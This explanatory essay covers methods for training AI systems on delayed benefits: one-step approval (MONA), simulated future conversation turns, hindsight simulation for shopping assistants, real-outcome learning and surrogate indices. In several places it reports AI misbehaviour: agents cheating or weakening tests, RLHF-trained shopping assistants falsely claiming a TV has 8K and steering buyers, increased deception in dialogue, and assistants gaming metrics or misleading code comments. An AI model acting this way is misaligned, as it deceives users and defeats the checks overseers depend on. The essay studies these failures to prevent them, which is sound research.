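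Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval. In the safest, evaluators ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. This is also the most restrictive, because the agent gets no credit for starting anything the evaluator couldn't complete. The researchers usually prefer to have evaluators predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task. At the other end of the range, evaluators watch the real outcome and calculate the approval from it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

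A more modest compromise is to show the evaluator only the immediate result of an action. For example, someone supervising an agent that books restaurants could see which page opens after a click. That would prevent many simple mistakes without revealing how the whole plan turns out, but it wouldn't help with actions whose benefits take a month to appear.

### The evaluator's foresight sets the limit

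Any method that doesn't use outcomes has to rely on predictions, even when they are wrong. The evaluator who counts half of the later benefit scores restructuring at 2, so the agent learns to patch. By Ngo's formula, this is equivalent to far-sighted training with a reward of 2 − 6 = −4 for restructuring instead of −1. The extra penalty of 3 equals the benefit the evaluator missed. In the programming test, the same kind of penalty cancelled the gain from cheating, but here it cancels part of a real benefit. MONA has no way to separate these cases, because in both the agent would gain something later that the evaluator didn't predict.

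The next table compares one-step approval with learning from later reward in three situations. In each, the agent chooses between a patch worth 3 and another action. In the first, the other action is restructuring, which the evaluator undervalues. In the second, the agent can restructure another program and exaggerates the benefit. The evaluator expects a total of 5, but the true total is 1. In the third, the agent can weaken the company's tests so that later changes appear to go smoothly. This does no real good, but the measured reward adds up to 7. The evaluator sees no point in it and gives it 0.

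| Situation | Better action | Choice with one-step approval | Choice with later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undervalued restructuring | Restructure | Patch | Restructure |
| Exaggerated restructuring | Patch | Restructure | Patch |
| Weakened tests | Patch | Patch | Weaken the tests |

One-step approval fails when the evaluator overestimates or underestimates an action's later benefit, while learning from later reward fails when the reward is measured wrongly. The evaluator in the last row only needs to see no benefit in the trick, not to recognize it. This protection is valuable, but it also works against good ideas that the evaluator doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback and say that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find a move like AlphaGo's move 37.

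Honest explanations from the agent could reduce undervaluation here too, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that asking for explanations makes one-step hacking more likely.

Developers can also let the agent learn from a few steps of real reward and use approval only for later steps. If the benefit of restructuring arrives three steps later and the agent counts real reward over five steps, it gets full credit for the benefit even if the evaluator expected none. In Camera Dropbox, counting more steps helped agents trained on approval with large errors, but it also made cheating more likely. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, agents could count more steps before they started to cheat. A developer rarely knows how many steps a hack would take, and benefits that take months to arrive will usually require counting more steps than seems safe.

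For those benefits, the agent still depends entirely on the evaluator's prediction.

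## Showing evaluators a simulated future

Developers can simulate what an action leads to and ask evaluators to judge the result, so that evaluators have less to predict themselves. Most of the research is on conversations, because a language model can play the user and the benefit of a reply often appears within a turn or two.

A clarifying question is one of the simplest actions an assistant can take that pays off later. Suppose someone asks who won the World Cup in 2019. That year South Africa won in men's rugby, England in men's cricket and the United States in women's soccer. An assistant that answers "South Africa" will satisfy only the users who meant rugby. Asking which sport the user means delays the answer by a turn, but the assistant can then give every user the right one.

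### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that chatbots rarely ask questions because evaluators judge only the next response, and so favor a complete answer based on a guess over a question that settles nothing yet. They propose letting the evaluator see one more exchange:

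1. The model writes several candidate questions and a direct answer.
2. The evaluator replies to each question according to what they meant.
3. The model uses each reply to give a final answer.
4. The evaluator checks whether it is the answer they wanted.

A candidate's score is the share of evaluators who end up with the answer they wanted, and the candidate with the higher score wins the comparison. If the evaluators are one fan of each sport, answering "South Africa" gets 1/3 and asking which sport the user means gets 1. Asking whether the user also wants to know the score of the final gets only 1/3, because the reply wouldn't tell the model which sport the user means. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages questions that don't help.

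The tie rule still puts almost no penalty on an extra turn. If nine out of ten users mean rugby, answering at once scores 0.9 and asking scores 1, so asking is preferred even though nine of the ten have to type a reply they would rather have skipped. If having to reply is as bad for each user as losing 0.15 of a right answer, asking is really worth only 0.85, which is less than the 0.9 for answering at once.

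Zhang and colleagues simulated these judgments, though people could also give them. They used real Google searches for which several annotators had found answers. Each distinct answer stood for one user, and a language model wrote that user's replies. The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 questions. The table shows the models' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and rise as a model finds more of the answers users wanted and gives fewer wrong ones.

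| Training | Turns the assistant takes | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, learned from examples | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, ordinary reward model | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, scored on the later answer | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, learned from examples | 1.1 to 1.4 | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
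| Asks or answers, scored on the later answer | about 1.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The ordinary reward model was trained on over 3.8 million comparisons of single responses. Scoring questions on the later answer instead added 4 to 6 points, so single-response ratings are a poor guide to which question to ask. But both of those models always ask, so comparing them can't show whether evaluators undervalue questions relative to direct answers. The last two rows come closer to showing this, because after training on the later answer, the Llama 2 version asked a question 56% of the time instead of 12%, and its score rose. The researchers didn't train a version that used ordinary ratings to choose between asking and answering, so we don't know how much evaluators undervalue questions, if at all.

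The models learned only a little about when to ask. The Llama 2 version recognized questions that it could safely answer 62% of the time, compared with 55% for a version that asked equally often but at random. A separate model trained to decide when to ask matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous more often, but led to slightly worse answers. One reason is that asking about an ambiguity helps only if the assistant can use the reply.

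The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of asking clarifying questions. Someone who asks who won the World Cup doesn't know the answer, but the language model playing that person receives it in advance. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that contained the answer, but a reply can still hint at it. When the model always asked a clarifying question, and those questions were scored on the later answer, scores rose by 12 to 15 points on unambiguous user questions, at least as much as on ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general, but some of that help may have come from hints that no real user could give.

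### Looking several turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, simulate more of the conversation and charge for its length. They take a candidate response, have GPT-4o-mini play a user with a particular goal, and let the conversation continue for a few turns. The response's reward is the average score of several such conversations:

Conversation score = success at the task − length penalty + engagement

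The length penalty grows with the number of tokens, up to a maximum of 1, and a language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. Asking a question therefore adds to the penalty, but it can make up for this if it prevents a long series of corrections.

One example shows undervaluation. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Response A supplies code right away, but the code also makes the text lowercase and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. Response B first asks about the user's preferences. A language model that judged immediate helpfulness preferred A. A test of the code gave both responses 0, because A's code was wrong and B had no code yet. After two or three turns of simulated conversation, B scored much higher because the user's reply led to a correct program.

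That is one example, judged by a language model, but looking ahead also helped more generally. On a document-writing task, training with one to three simulated turns produced better documents and shorter conversations than training on immediate rewards. Wu and colleagues recommend two turns as a compromise between quality and computation. The next table compares the model before training, the same model instructed to ask questions, and one of the trained versions.

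| Task | Untrained | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of document to the target (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline improvement of 18.5% is an average of relative gains over the model with instructions, so the rise from 12.5% to 16.5% in mathematics counts as 32%. Asking questions also reduced the amount of text to read. The trained model wrote about 2,400 tokens per mathematics conversation, compared with 3,400 before training.

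The trained model sometimes asked for clarification it didn't need. On a separate set of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) finds that success rates can hide this problem. Some models it tested often worked out what the user wanted but scored poorly once the researchers subtracted penalties for asking questions.

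Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Of those who used the trained model, 57% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the untrained one. Users of the trained model also finished about 10% sooner. Participants rated the document after finishing it, so their ratings could reflect any benefit from questions the assistant asked early on. Ratings of the interaction rose over time with the trained model but fell between the sixth and ninth turns with the untrained one. This is consistent with people undervaluing questions early in a conversation, but the assistants differed in other ways too.

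Some people can't answer a clarifying question because they don't yet know what they want. Someone might ask for a personal essay with an unusual tone and recognize the right tone only after reading a draft that is too emotional. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates such users by giving each one a tree of wishes that runs from vague to specific. A simulated user might start with "an animal", move to "a pet" and end with "a tabby cat", but can't mention a wish until the assistant has asked about it or shown something related. The assistant earns 1 point for each wish it helps the user discover and loses up to 1 point for a long response.

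With these simulated users, CollabLLM did no better than the model it started from, uncovering 37% of the wishes in creative writing, while the original model uncovered 38%. The DiscoverLLM version of the same model uncovered 42%, partly by offering alternatives when a user seemed unsure. So whether a delayed payoff appears can depend on the kind of simulated user.

In a study of 75 people by Kim and colleagues, 84% of those who used DiscoverLLM rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model. With about 25 people in each group, that difference is one person. People using DiscoverLLM were already more satisfied by the third turn, which was a clearer benefit.

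### Rating advice after learning how it turned out

The benefits of clarifying questions appear within the conversation, but the value of shopping advice depends on what the customer buys afterward. Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), therefore continues the simulation past the end of the chat. They tested it on the shopping assistant described earlier and on assistants that recommended restaurants and online courses.

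In the shopping task, the customer sees three products but not their features. The customer needs one feature, such as 8K resolution, and usually prefers a lower price. The assistant can see all the features. Training then works as follows:

1. The customer talks to the assistant and buys one of the products or nothing.
2. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, simulates the outcome. The customer might learn, for example, that the new TV lacks 8K.
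3. The customer goes through the same process at a second store and then says which store's service was better.
4. The assistant learns from these comparisons through ordinary RLHF or DPO.

In these experiments, the language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and also served as the world model, so every judgment that trained the assistants came from a language model playing the user.

Liang and colleagues explain why the timing matters by comparing two estimates of the user's utility, U, the discounted total of rewards the user gets after the conversation.

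Foresight value = average of U, with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = average of U, with s drawn from P(s | m)

Here s is the true state of the world, such as which TVs have 8K, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. The function b gives the user's beliefs about s. P gives the world model's beliefs, based on its own information m. The user's state of mind affects both values because it determines what the user buys. In the foresight value, it also determines how good the purchase seems.

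In one test conversation, TV A cost $1,860 and had 8K, TV B cost $1,010 and had no listed resolution, and TV C cost $1,438 and had 8K. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K, so the customer bought B. The assistant trained with hindsight correctly recommended C.

The researchers set utility at −1 for a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. Buying A for $1,860 when C is also suitable therefore has a utility of 0.77. The table shows the average utility of each purchase if a TV with an unspecified resolution has a 20% chance of being 8K.

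| Basis of the judgment | Honest advice, customer buys C | False claim, customer buys B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own forecast | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| World model that puts the chance at 20% | 0.94 | −0.60 |
| World model that puts the chance at 60% | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| World model that puts the chance at 95% | 0.72 | 0.90 |

C is worth slightly less than 1 because B would have been a cheaper suitable choice if it turned out to have 8K.

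If the customer's forecast determines the reward, the false claim increases the reward by raising the customer's estimate for B from 20% to 100%. With a simulated outcome, the claim can change which TV the customer buys but not what the world model predicts about that TV, so the assistant gains nothing by making B sound better than it is. A badly mistaken world model can still reward the wrong purchase, as in the last row, but the assistant can't cause or worsen that mistake. This protection works only if the world model's input excludes the conversation.

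### What the shopping assistants learned

Liang and colleagues generated 10,000 training comparisons for each task. They usually gave customers only partial hindsight, meaning limited information about the outcome. The table shows the average utility of purchases for a shopping assistant based on Llama 2.

| Training method | Immediate ratings | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.51 | 0.18 |
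| RLHF with a reward model | −0.71 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed. Yet average satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. When a copy of the small assistant model replaced the large world model, RLHF with partial hindsight still had a utility of 0.12. Rough predictions were good enough in this task, which mainly required checking a product against a list of features.

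On a set of tests for made-up information, unrelated to shopping, an assistant based on Llama 3 averaged 44% accuracy before training, 43% after shopping training with immediate ratings and 50% after shopping training with hindsight. Training on one narrow task can therefore change how truthful a model is on other tasks, although the study didn't test whether it also makes the model more or less short-sighted.

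Other research suggests that RLHF encourages deception mainly when deception helps the model succeed. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared Llama models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In a conversation about housing, the assistants misled their partners more than the original models did, by 32% for a smaller model and 235% for a larger one. In cooperative conversations about nutrition and charity, the training reduced deception.

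An assistant trained with partial hindsight could still mislead customers. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant called the $950 one the only suitable option. The customer bought it and found that it did have adjustable racks, so they had no reason to complain in the simulated outcome. The purchase was worth 0.81 instead of 1, but the customer could discover that only by learning about the cheaper one. This resembles the problem Lang and colleagues described, in which a policy benefits from what the evaluator can't see.

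### The study of 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants based on Llama 3 with 200 people recruited online. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half one trained with partial hindsight. Participants chose what to ask from a short menu, read replies the assistants had written in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

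| Measure | Immediate-feedback assistant (RLHF) | Hindsight assistant (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer could have learned almost nothing from the immediate ratings about which assistant was better. After participants learned the outcome, their rating of the RLHF assistant fell by more than a point, while the rating of the RLHS assistant stayed the same. In the RLHS group, people who got more utility also tended to give higher immediate ratings. The RLHF group showed no significant link between utility and immediate ratings.

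The differences are large, and the published p-value for utility is 4 × 10⁻⁸. That calculation treats the 100 people in each group as independent, but each person used one of only ten shopping scenarios. The study is therefore convincing about those scenarios but less so about shopping advice in general. The hindsight was also milder than in the later ratings people gave in daily life. Participants finished in about five minutes, bought nothing with their own money, and learned the outcome by reading it.

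The researchers checked whether the language model simulated customers realistically. In ten scenarios from the training data, 30 people per scenario decided at each of two stores whether to buy a product or leave, then chose the store they preferred. The model's choice matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten are still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%, and a majority vote hides disagreement among individuals. The description of this check doesn't mention showing people the outcomes, so the check may cover only their immediate judgments.

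Real people's immediate ratings might not have trained the same deceptive assistant, because participants rated the two assistants almost equally at first. They might have shown a stronger preference if they had compared two stores directly. The study still shows that an assistant trained on a language model's simulated hindsight can give real people better advice.

### Inflated expectations and undervalued questions

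The shopping experiments mostly correct inflated expectations. Customers expect a TV to have 8K, learn that it doesn't, and lower their rating.

Honest advice can also disappoint customers at first, for example by telling them that no cheap TV meets their requirement. If people initially undervalued such advice, their ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant should have risen once they knew the outcome. The average rating barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, so there was no sign that they had undervalued it.

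But the study would have missed some cases of undervaluation, because participants who bought nothing received no further information. Suppose a customer decides against a good TV because the assistant failed to mention that it had 8K. The customer never learns that it did, and so has no reason to change the rating. To correct this kind of error, the simulation has to show what would have happened if the person had chosen the option they rejected.

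Two studies of clarifying questions score a response by what follows it. Zhang and colleagues compare the answer a user gets after a clarifying question with the answer the user would have received right away. Wu and colleagues simulate what would follow each candidate response. Both methods can raise the score of an action that looked worse at first. However, the evidence that evaluators undervalue such actions comes mainly from language models acting as evaluators. Neither study had people compare a question with a direct answer, then compare them again after seeing what followed.

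### When simulated users are too cooperative

All of these methods depend on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by training copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users. One was a language model told to play a user, the usual approach. Another was the same model trained to imitate users' messages from real chatbot conversations.

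Language models playing users are unusually easy to help because they tend to write clear, cooperative and predictable messages, while people leave things out, express themselves confusingly and get frustrated. The researchers scored each assistant from 0 to 100 with both simulated users. They also had 283 people compare pairs of assistants over at least five turns of a writing task.

| Test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with imitation of real users |
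|---|---|---|---|
| Score with role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with imitation of real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that user but made no detectable difference with real people. A developer who tested only in the simulation would have thought the assistant was much better. Using a more capable language model as the role-playing user didn't significantly improve the assistant. Using larger models to imitate real users did help, raising the assistant's win rate over the untrained version from 68% to 75% on a separate test of real users' requests.

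CollabLLM also used a role-playing model and still did well with people. The two studies trained different assistants, used different rewards, and asked people for different judgments. Wu and colleagues' participants rated a finished document. Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two responses at every turn, before seeing where either would lead, so they may have undervalued a response that asked a useful question. The assistant trained on imitations of real users did tend to win more often in later turns.

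Newer methods try to make simulated users less ideal. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) leaves the simulated user unchanged but degrades its messages before they reach the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users to evaluate the assistant from their own point of view after every turn. Simulated users with realistic opinions could bring back the original problem, because they might be annoyed by a question before seeing its benefit. For actions with delayed benefits, the simulation should reproduce how people behave during the conversation but leave the important judgment until afterward.

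These studies extend the idea of simulated futures but do not repeat the shopping experiment. Liang and colleagues published RLHS at a major language-processing conference in July 2026, but this was the same work rather than an independent replication.

### Futures that are too long or too complex

A simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers N steps, the unseen future can change the difference in value between two options by at most:

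Maximum error = γ^(N + 1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the maximum error is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is still about 60 after 50 steps. The guarantee is therefore weak when distant rewards matter a lot, which is when an evaluator most needs help.

A short simulation can even make undervaluation worse. The evaluator who gives half credit to later benefits scores restructuring at 2. If a simulation ends before the later work becomes easier, it shows only the initial cost of 1, and an evaluator who assumes there are no later benefits will lower the score to −1.

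A longer simulation helps only if it predicts the benefit and the evaluator gives that prediction enough weight. Evaluators, whether people or models, may also misread a simulation or trust it too much. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that forcing AI agents to consult simulated futures can make them perform worse.

It is also harder to keep the assistant from influencing the prediction when the task is writing software. A world model doesn't need the conversation to predict whether a TV has 8K, but it has to read the assistant's code to predict how easy a program will be to maintain. The assistant could learn to add comments that make the code look easier to change than it is. Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment failed in a similar way when a fixed model read each summary and provided the approval.

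Developers could avoid some of this by testing likely future changes instead of predicting how they would go. They could have several agents make the same ten plausible changes to the patched program and the restructured one, then compare how long the work takes and how many tests fail. They would still have to guess which changes the company will want, but they could measure how restructuring affects those changes. There is no comparable shortcut for finding out whether a student will become a better writer over a year.

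Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not capture processes with many stages. Denton and colleagues describe effects that are even harder to simulate, such as a gradual loss of skills or changes in relationships, which can add up across workplaces and communities. A simulated user can learn from records of past chats how people reply to a question, but those records contain little about how people changed afterward. Researchers would have to follow real users long enough to observe such changes before they could build a simulator that predicts them.

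## Waiting for real outcomes

Following real users would also let developers train models on what happened, without having to simulate or predict it. For example, a coding agent could restructure a program, and a month later the agent's developer could measure how long the next few changes took and reward the agent for the time it saved.

### The argument for learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the best-known case for training on real outcomes. They use "prejudgement" for ratings that people give before an action has had its consequences. An agent trained on such ratings, they argue, "cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater". They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the agent's environment, such as exam results for a language tutor or sleep and resting heart rate for a health assistant.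 A person's report also counts as grounded if it describes a consequence, such as how a cake tasted, rather than predicting one from the recipe.

Silver and Sutton call this ceiling on performance "impenetrable", which is too strong. An evaluator who counts 70% of the later benefit still ranks restructuring above the patch, and people can often recognize a better solution than they could have written. The ceiling is real when evaluators undervalue an action so much that they prefer a worse one. Silver and Sutton's examples of agents that went beyond human knowledge also come from settings where success is unusually easy to check. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, where the rules determine the winner, and AlphaProof learned mathematics with software that checked every proof.

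The main reply is that outcomes elsewhere are only measurements, and a measurement can improve while the thing it stands for does not. A health assistant rewarded for lowering people's resting heart rate could earn a high reward by steering them toward drugs that slow the heart, even if the drugs didn't make them healthier. Grounded rewards remove the evaluator's forecasting errors, but they work only if the developer measured the right thing.

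Silver and Sutton expect this problem. They suggest a reward function that combines several signals according to the user's goal and changes in response to the user's feedback. If an agent pursued a badly chosen goal, people would show concern and the reward would change before the damage became extreme. They admit this guarantees nothing. It also brings back human judgment, and it works only if people notice the problem in time and the agent hasn't learned to keep them happy despite it.

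### From an action to its outcome

A developer who wants to train on real consequences has to choose an outcome to measure and decide how long to wait for it. A longer wait captures more of the benefit but gives unrelated events more time to affect the result. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a podcast recommender at the streaming service Spotify that learns from 60 days of listening. They chose 60 days because it was long enough to show whether someone had made a habit of a podcast and short enough to measure in an experiment. For restructured code, waiting for a certain number of later changes might be better, since some programs go untouched for months.

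Linking the outcome to the action is harder. Maystre and colleagues compare it to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health. The usual solution is to assign actions at random and compare the two groups' average outcomes, because other influences then affect both groups alike. But several actions may contribute to the same outcome. If someone finds a podcast through one recommendation and keeps listening because the system recommends it again, the first recommendation was valuable partly because of the later ones.

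The developer also has to collect the outcome, and someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't agreed to let a company track their health. Even a two-day follow-up can be intrusive. BITE, for example, read people's email to decide when to ask for a second rating. Developers should at least ask permission first, explain what they will collect and for how long, and let people withdraw. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studies small models that could learn overnight on the user's device, so that the conversations never leave it. This protects privacy, but developers would still need consent. The people who agree to a follow-up and stay for it may also be unrepresentative, because those who gave up on the assistant after bad advice are the least likely to answer.

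Users can report an outcome only if they can see it. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, an agent handled simulated customer-service requests, and a separate model read the customers' reactions to decide which attempts the agent should learn from. The customers saw the conversation but not the database where the agent was supposed to make the changes they requested. As a result, 80% of the attempts selected for training were failures that the customers had thanked the agent for. Waiting to collect feedback would help only if the customers found out in the meantime that their requests had failed.

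By the time an outcome arrives, the developer may have retrained the model several times. The record still shows what followed from the old action, but the new model may no longer take that action, or may handle its effects differently. If a newer coding agent can work in messy code as easily as in tidy code, restructuring the code no longer brings the later benefit of 6. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty at online platforms, where engineers often keep changing a feature during a long experiment, so the result describes a series of versions rather than a single one. Developers can keep an old version running for comparison, which is expensive, or give more weight to records of actions that the current model would still take, which leaves less usable data.

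### The price of waiting

A 30-day wait allows at most 12 successive rounds of feedback a year, and Spotify's 60-day wait allows at most 6. The developer may still collect plenty of data by tracking thousands of actions in parallel, but the model has to wait for the results of one round before it can learn from them and try something better. Silver and Sutton consider this delay a possible safety benefit, because it would slow any AI that was improving itself through physical experiments.

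The number of cases matters too. The usual rule for comparing two actions is:

Cases needed per group = 16 / d²

Here d is the effect size, the difference between the two average outcomes divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold. The last column below shows how often the better action would also have the better result if the developer compared only one case of each, assuming outcomes follow a bell curve.

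| Effect size | Cases per group | Better action wins a single comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 53% |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 51% |

Small effects are common. Carrell and West, for example, found an effect of 0.05 for better calculus professors. If half the people in a study of an effect that small dropped out before the outcome was measured, the developer would have to start with 12,800 people per group.

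A reward model can learn from many similar actions at once, so training doesn't have to settle each comparison separately. Averaging over more cases reduces the noise in real outcomes, but not an evaluator's bias. If an unbiased outcome favors the better action 53% of the time, 100 comparisons are nearly useless for identifying that action, but 10,000 make it clear. Averaging also limits the damage from outcome bias, since good and bad luck tend to cancel out.

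Accurate feedback can still be too scarce. In a simulated shopping task, Kongsilp tested a cautious method for reading users' reactions that rarely let a failure into the training data but accepted few attempts overall. For two weeks, four of the five models trained this way performed close to models trained on true outcomes. By day 60, they had declined to the level of models that judged their own work. The models were very small and the users were simulated, so the timing may not carry over to larger systems.

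### Early signs of a later outcome

Developers don't have to wait for every outcome if something measurable sooner predicts it. Cancer researchers, for instance, often use tumor size as a surrogate, or stand-in, for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into one prediction:

Surrogate index = average long-term outcome of past people with the same early results and background

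The estimated effect of a new action is the average index of the people who got it minus the average index of those who didn't.

One of their examples is a policy that reduces class size, where the long-term outcome might be high school graduation and the early results are mathematics and reading scores. Suppose that in past records the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.3 higher for each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the index predicts that the graduation rate will rise by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

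This prediction is valid under three assumptions:

- Within the experiment, nothing that affects the outcome also determines who gets the action, once the researchers account for people's backgrounds. Random assignment takes care of this.
- The early results carry the whole effect. Among people with the same scores and background, knowing who was in a small class tells you nothing more about who will graduate. This is the surrogacy assumption.
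- Scores predict graduation in the same way in the past records and in the new experiment.

The surrogacy assumption is usually the weak point. Athey and colleagues note that smaller classes may affect later earnings through skills that test scores don't measure. Researchers also can't check the assumption with only past records and a short experiment, because neither shows both who received the action and the long-term outcome.

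They tested the method on a job training program in California that already had nine years of results. They hid the long-term results for participants in Riverside and predicted them from the first six quarters, using records from three other places. The predicted effect on employment was close to the real one, and its standard error was 35% smaller because the index leaves out much of the later variation unrelated to the program. But the standard error doesn't account for the chance that the surrogacy assumption is wrong, so it can make the prediction look more certain than it is.

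*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) used 200 experiments at Netflix to compare decisions based on a surrogate index with decisions based on two months of data. Of the changes that would have been approved using the index, 79% also passed after two months, and these made up 65% of all the changes that passed. If 20 of the 200 changes passed after two months, using the index would have meant approving 13 of them, missing 7 and wrongly approving 3 or 4 others. About 95% of the decisions would be right, mostly because changes that do nothing would be correctly rejected.

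### A recommender trained on two months of listening

Spotify's podcast recommender used to show people whatever they were most likely to try. Maystre and colleagues multiplied that probability by a forecast of what would follow:

Score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected days of return in the next 60 days)

Suppose a listener has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would come back to it on 2 later days if they did. The same listener has a 6% chance of trying a history show and would come back to that on 9 later days. The interview show scores 0.3 and the history show 0.6, but the old system would recommend the interview show.

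The researchers tested the new score on a banner that recommended a single podcast. Among people for whom the choice of method made a difference, the new score led to fewer first listens but 81% more minutes spent listening to the recommended show over 60 days. In a nine-week test on a whole row of recommendations, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher in the eighth week. The gain took many weeks to appear in full, so a short test would have underestimated it.

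This system also relies on a surrogacy assumption, which is that a listener's later habits don't depend on how they found the show. The researchers estimated how many days listeners would return using data from people who found shows anywhere in the app, including through search. These forecasts were almost perfectly accurate for people who found shows through the banner.

Forecasting only the return to the recommended show also made learning far easier. In illustrative tests, it reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with more general methods. Similarly, an AI assistant's developer could measure how easy the restructured file is to change, instead of the whole company's productivity. However, a narrow measure misses indirect effects, such as one podcast replacing another.

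### How training can break the indicator

Suppose a developer now trains an AI tutor to raise the index for graduation. The tutor learns to drill the questions most likely to appear on the mathematics test, and scores rise by 10 points. The index predicts that the graduation rate will rise by 5 percentage points, but students understand mathematics no better than before, and the rate doesn't change. Scores predicted graduation in past records because students usually raised their scores by learning. The tutor raises scores without that learning, so training rewards it for an increase in graduation that doesn't happen.

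The index can also undervalue a real benefit. A tutor that taught students to keep going after a setback might raise the graduation rate by 3 points without changing test scores, and the index would show no benefit. An indicator can therefore produce both of the errors that evaluators make.

Sigerson and colleagues, who collected the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, give an example of the first problem. A company might find that people who are active after 7 days are usually still active after 60, then send everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity after 7 days would go up, but it would no longer predict activity after 60.

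Most of these experts thought that early and later effects rarely have opposite signs. Microsoft researchers once reported that they couldn't find a single experiment in which a clear result in one direction later became a clear result in the other. But companies run few long experiments, and they usually stop changes with very bad early results, so they seldom learn whether such a change would have turned out well later.

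The exceptions included changes to the quality of content, which is uncomfortably close to what AI developers want to improve. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than a comparison group's after three months. When Facebook sent fewer, more relevant notifications, people spent less time there at first but more after a year. Both changes paid off later, and a short test would have undervalued them. The reverse happened when Facebook stopped penalizing clickbait and other low-quality material for some users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

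In all of these cases, the later outcome measured was still product use. The cases show that early use can predict later use poorly, but not whether people were better off.

### Which outcome to wait for

Continued use is easy to measure, and people return to things that help them, but they also return to things they have come to depend on. Some people stop because they got the help they needed, such as a student who learns enough Spanish to no longer need a tutor. A developer who rewarded continued use would undervalue that tutor even after waiting a year.

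Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, propose looking at human well-being instead. They divide it into four parts and review research on how AI affects each.

| Part of well-being | Benefit now | Possible cost later |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Faster work with less mental effort | Weaker critical thinking, memory and expertise |
| Social health | Companionship and practice for hard conversations | Weaker social skills and less patience with people |
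| Affective well-being | Comfort at any hour | Emotional dependence and lower resilience |
| Identity and agency | More confidence and room to explore one's identity | Less trust in one's own judgment and less sense of purpose at work |

In one study, cancer specialists who used AI for a year became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. But AI companions can reduce long-term loneliness in people who already have some social contacts, and carefully designed tutors can support learning. Because the same amount of use could accompany either a benefit or a harm, a developer would need a separate measure to tell them apart, such as how well the specialists diagnose patients without AI.

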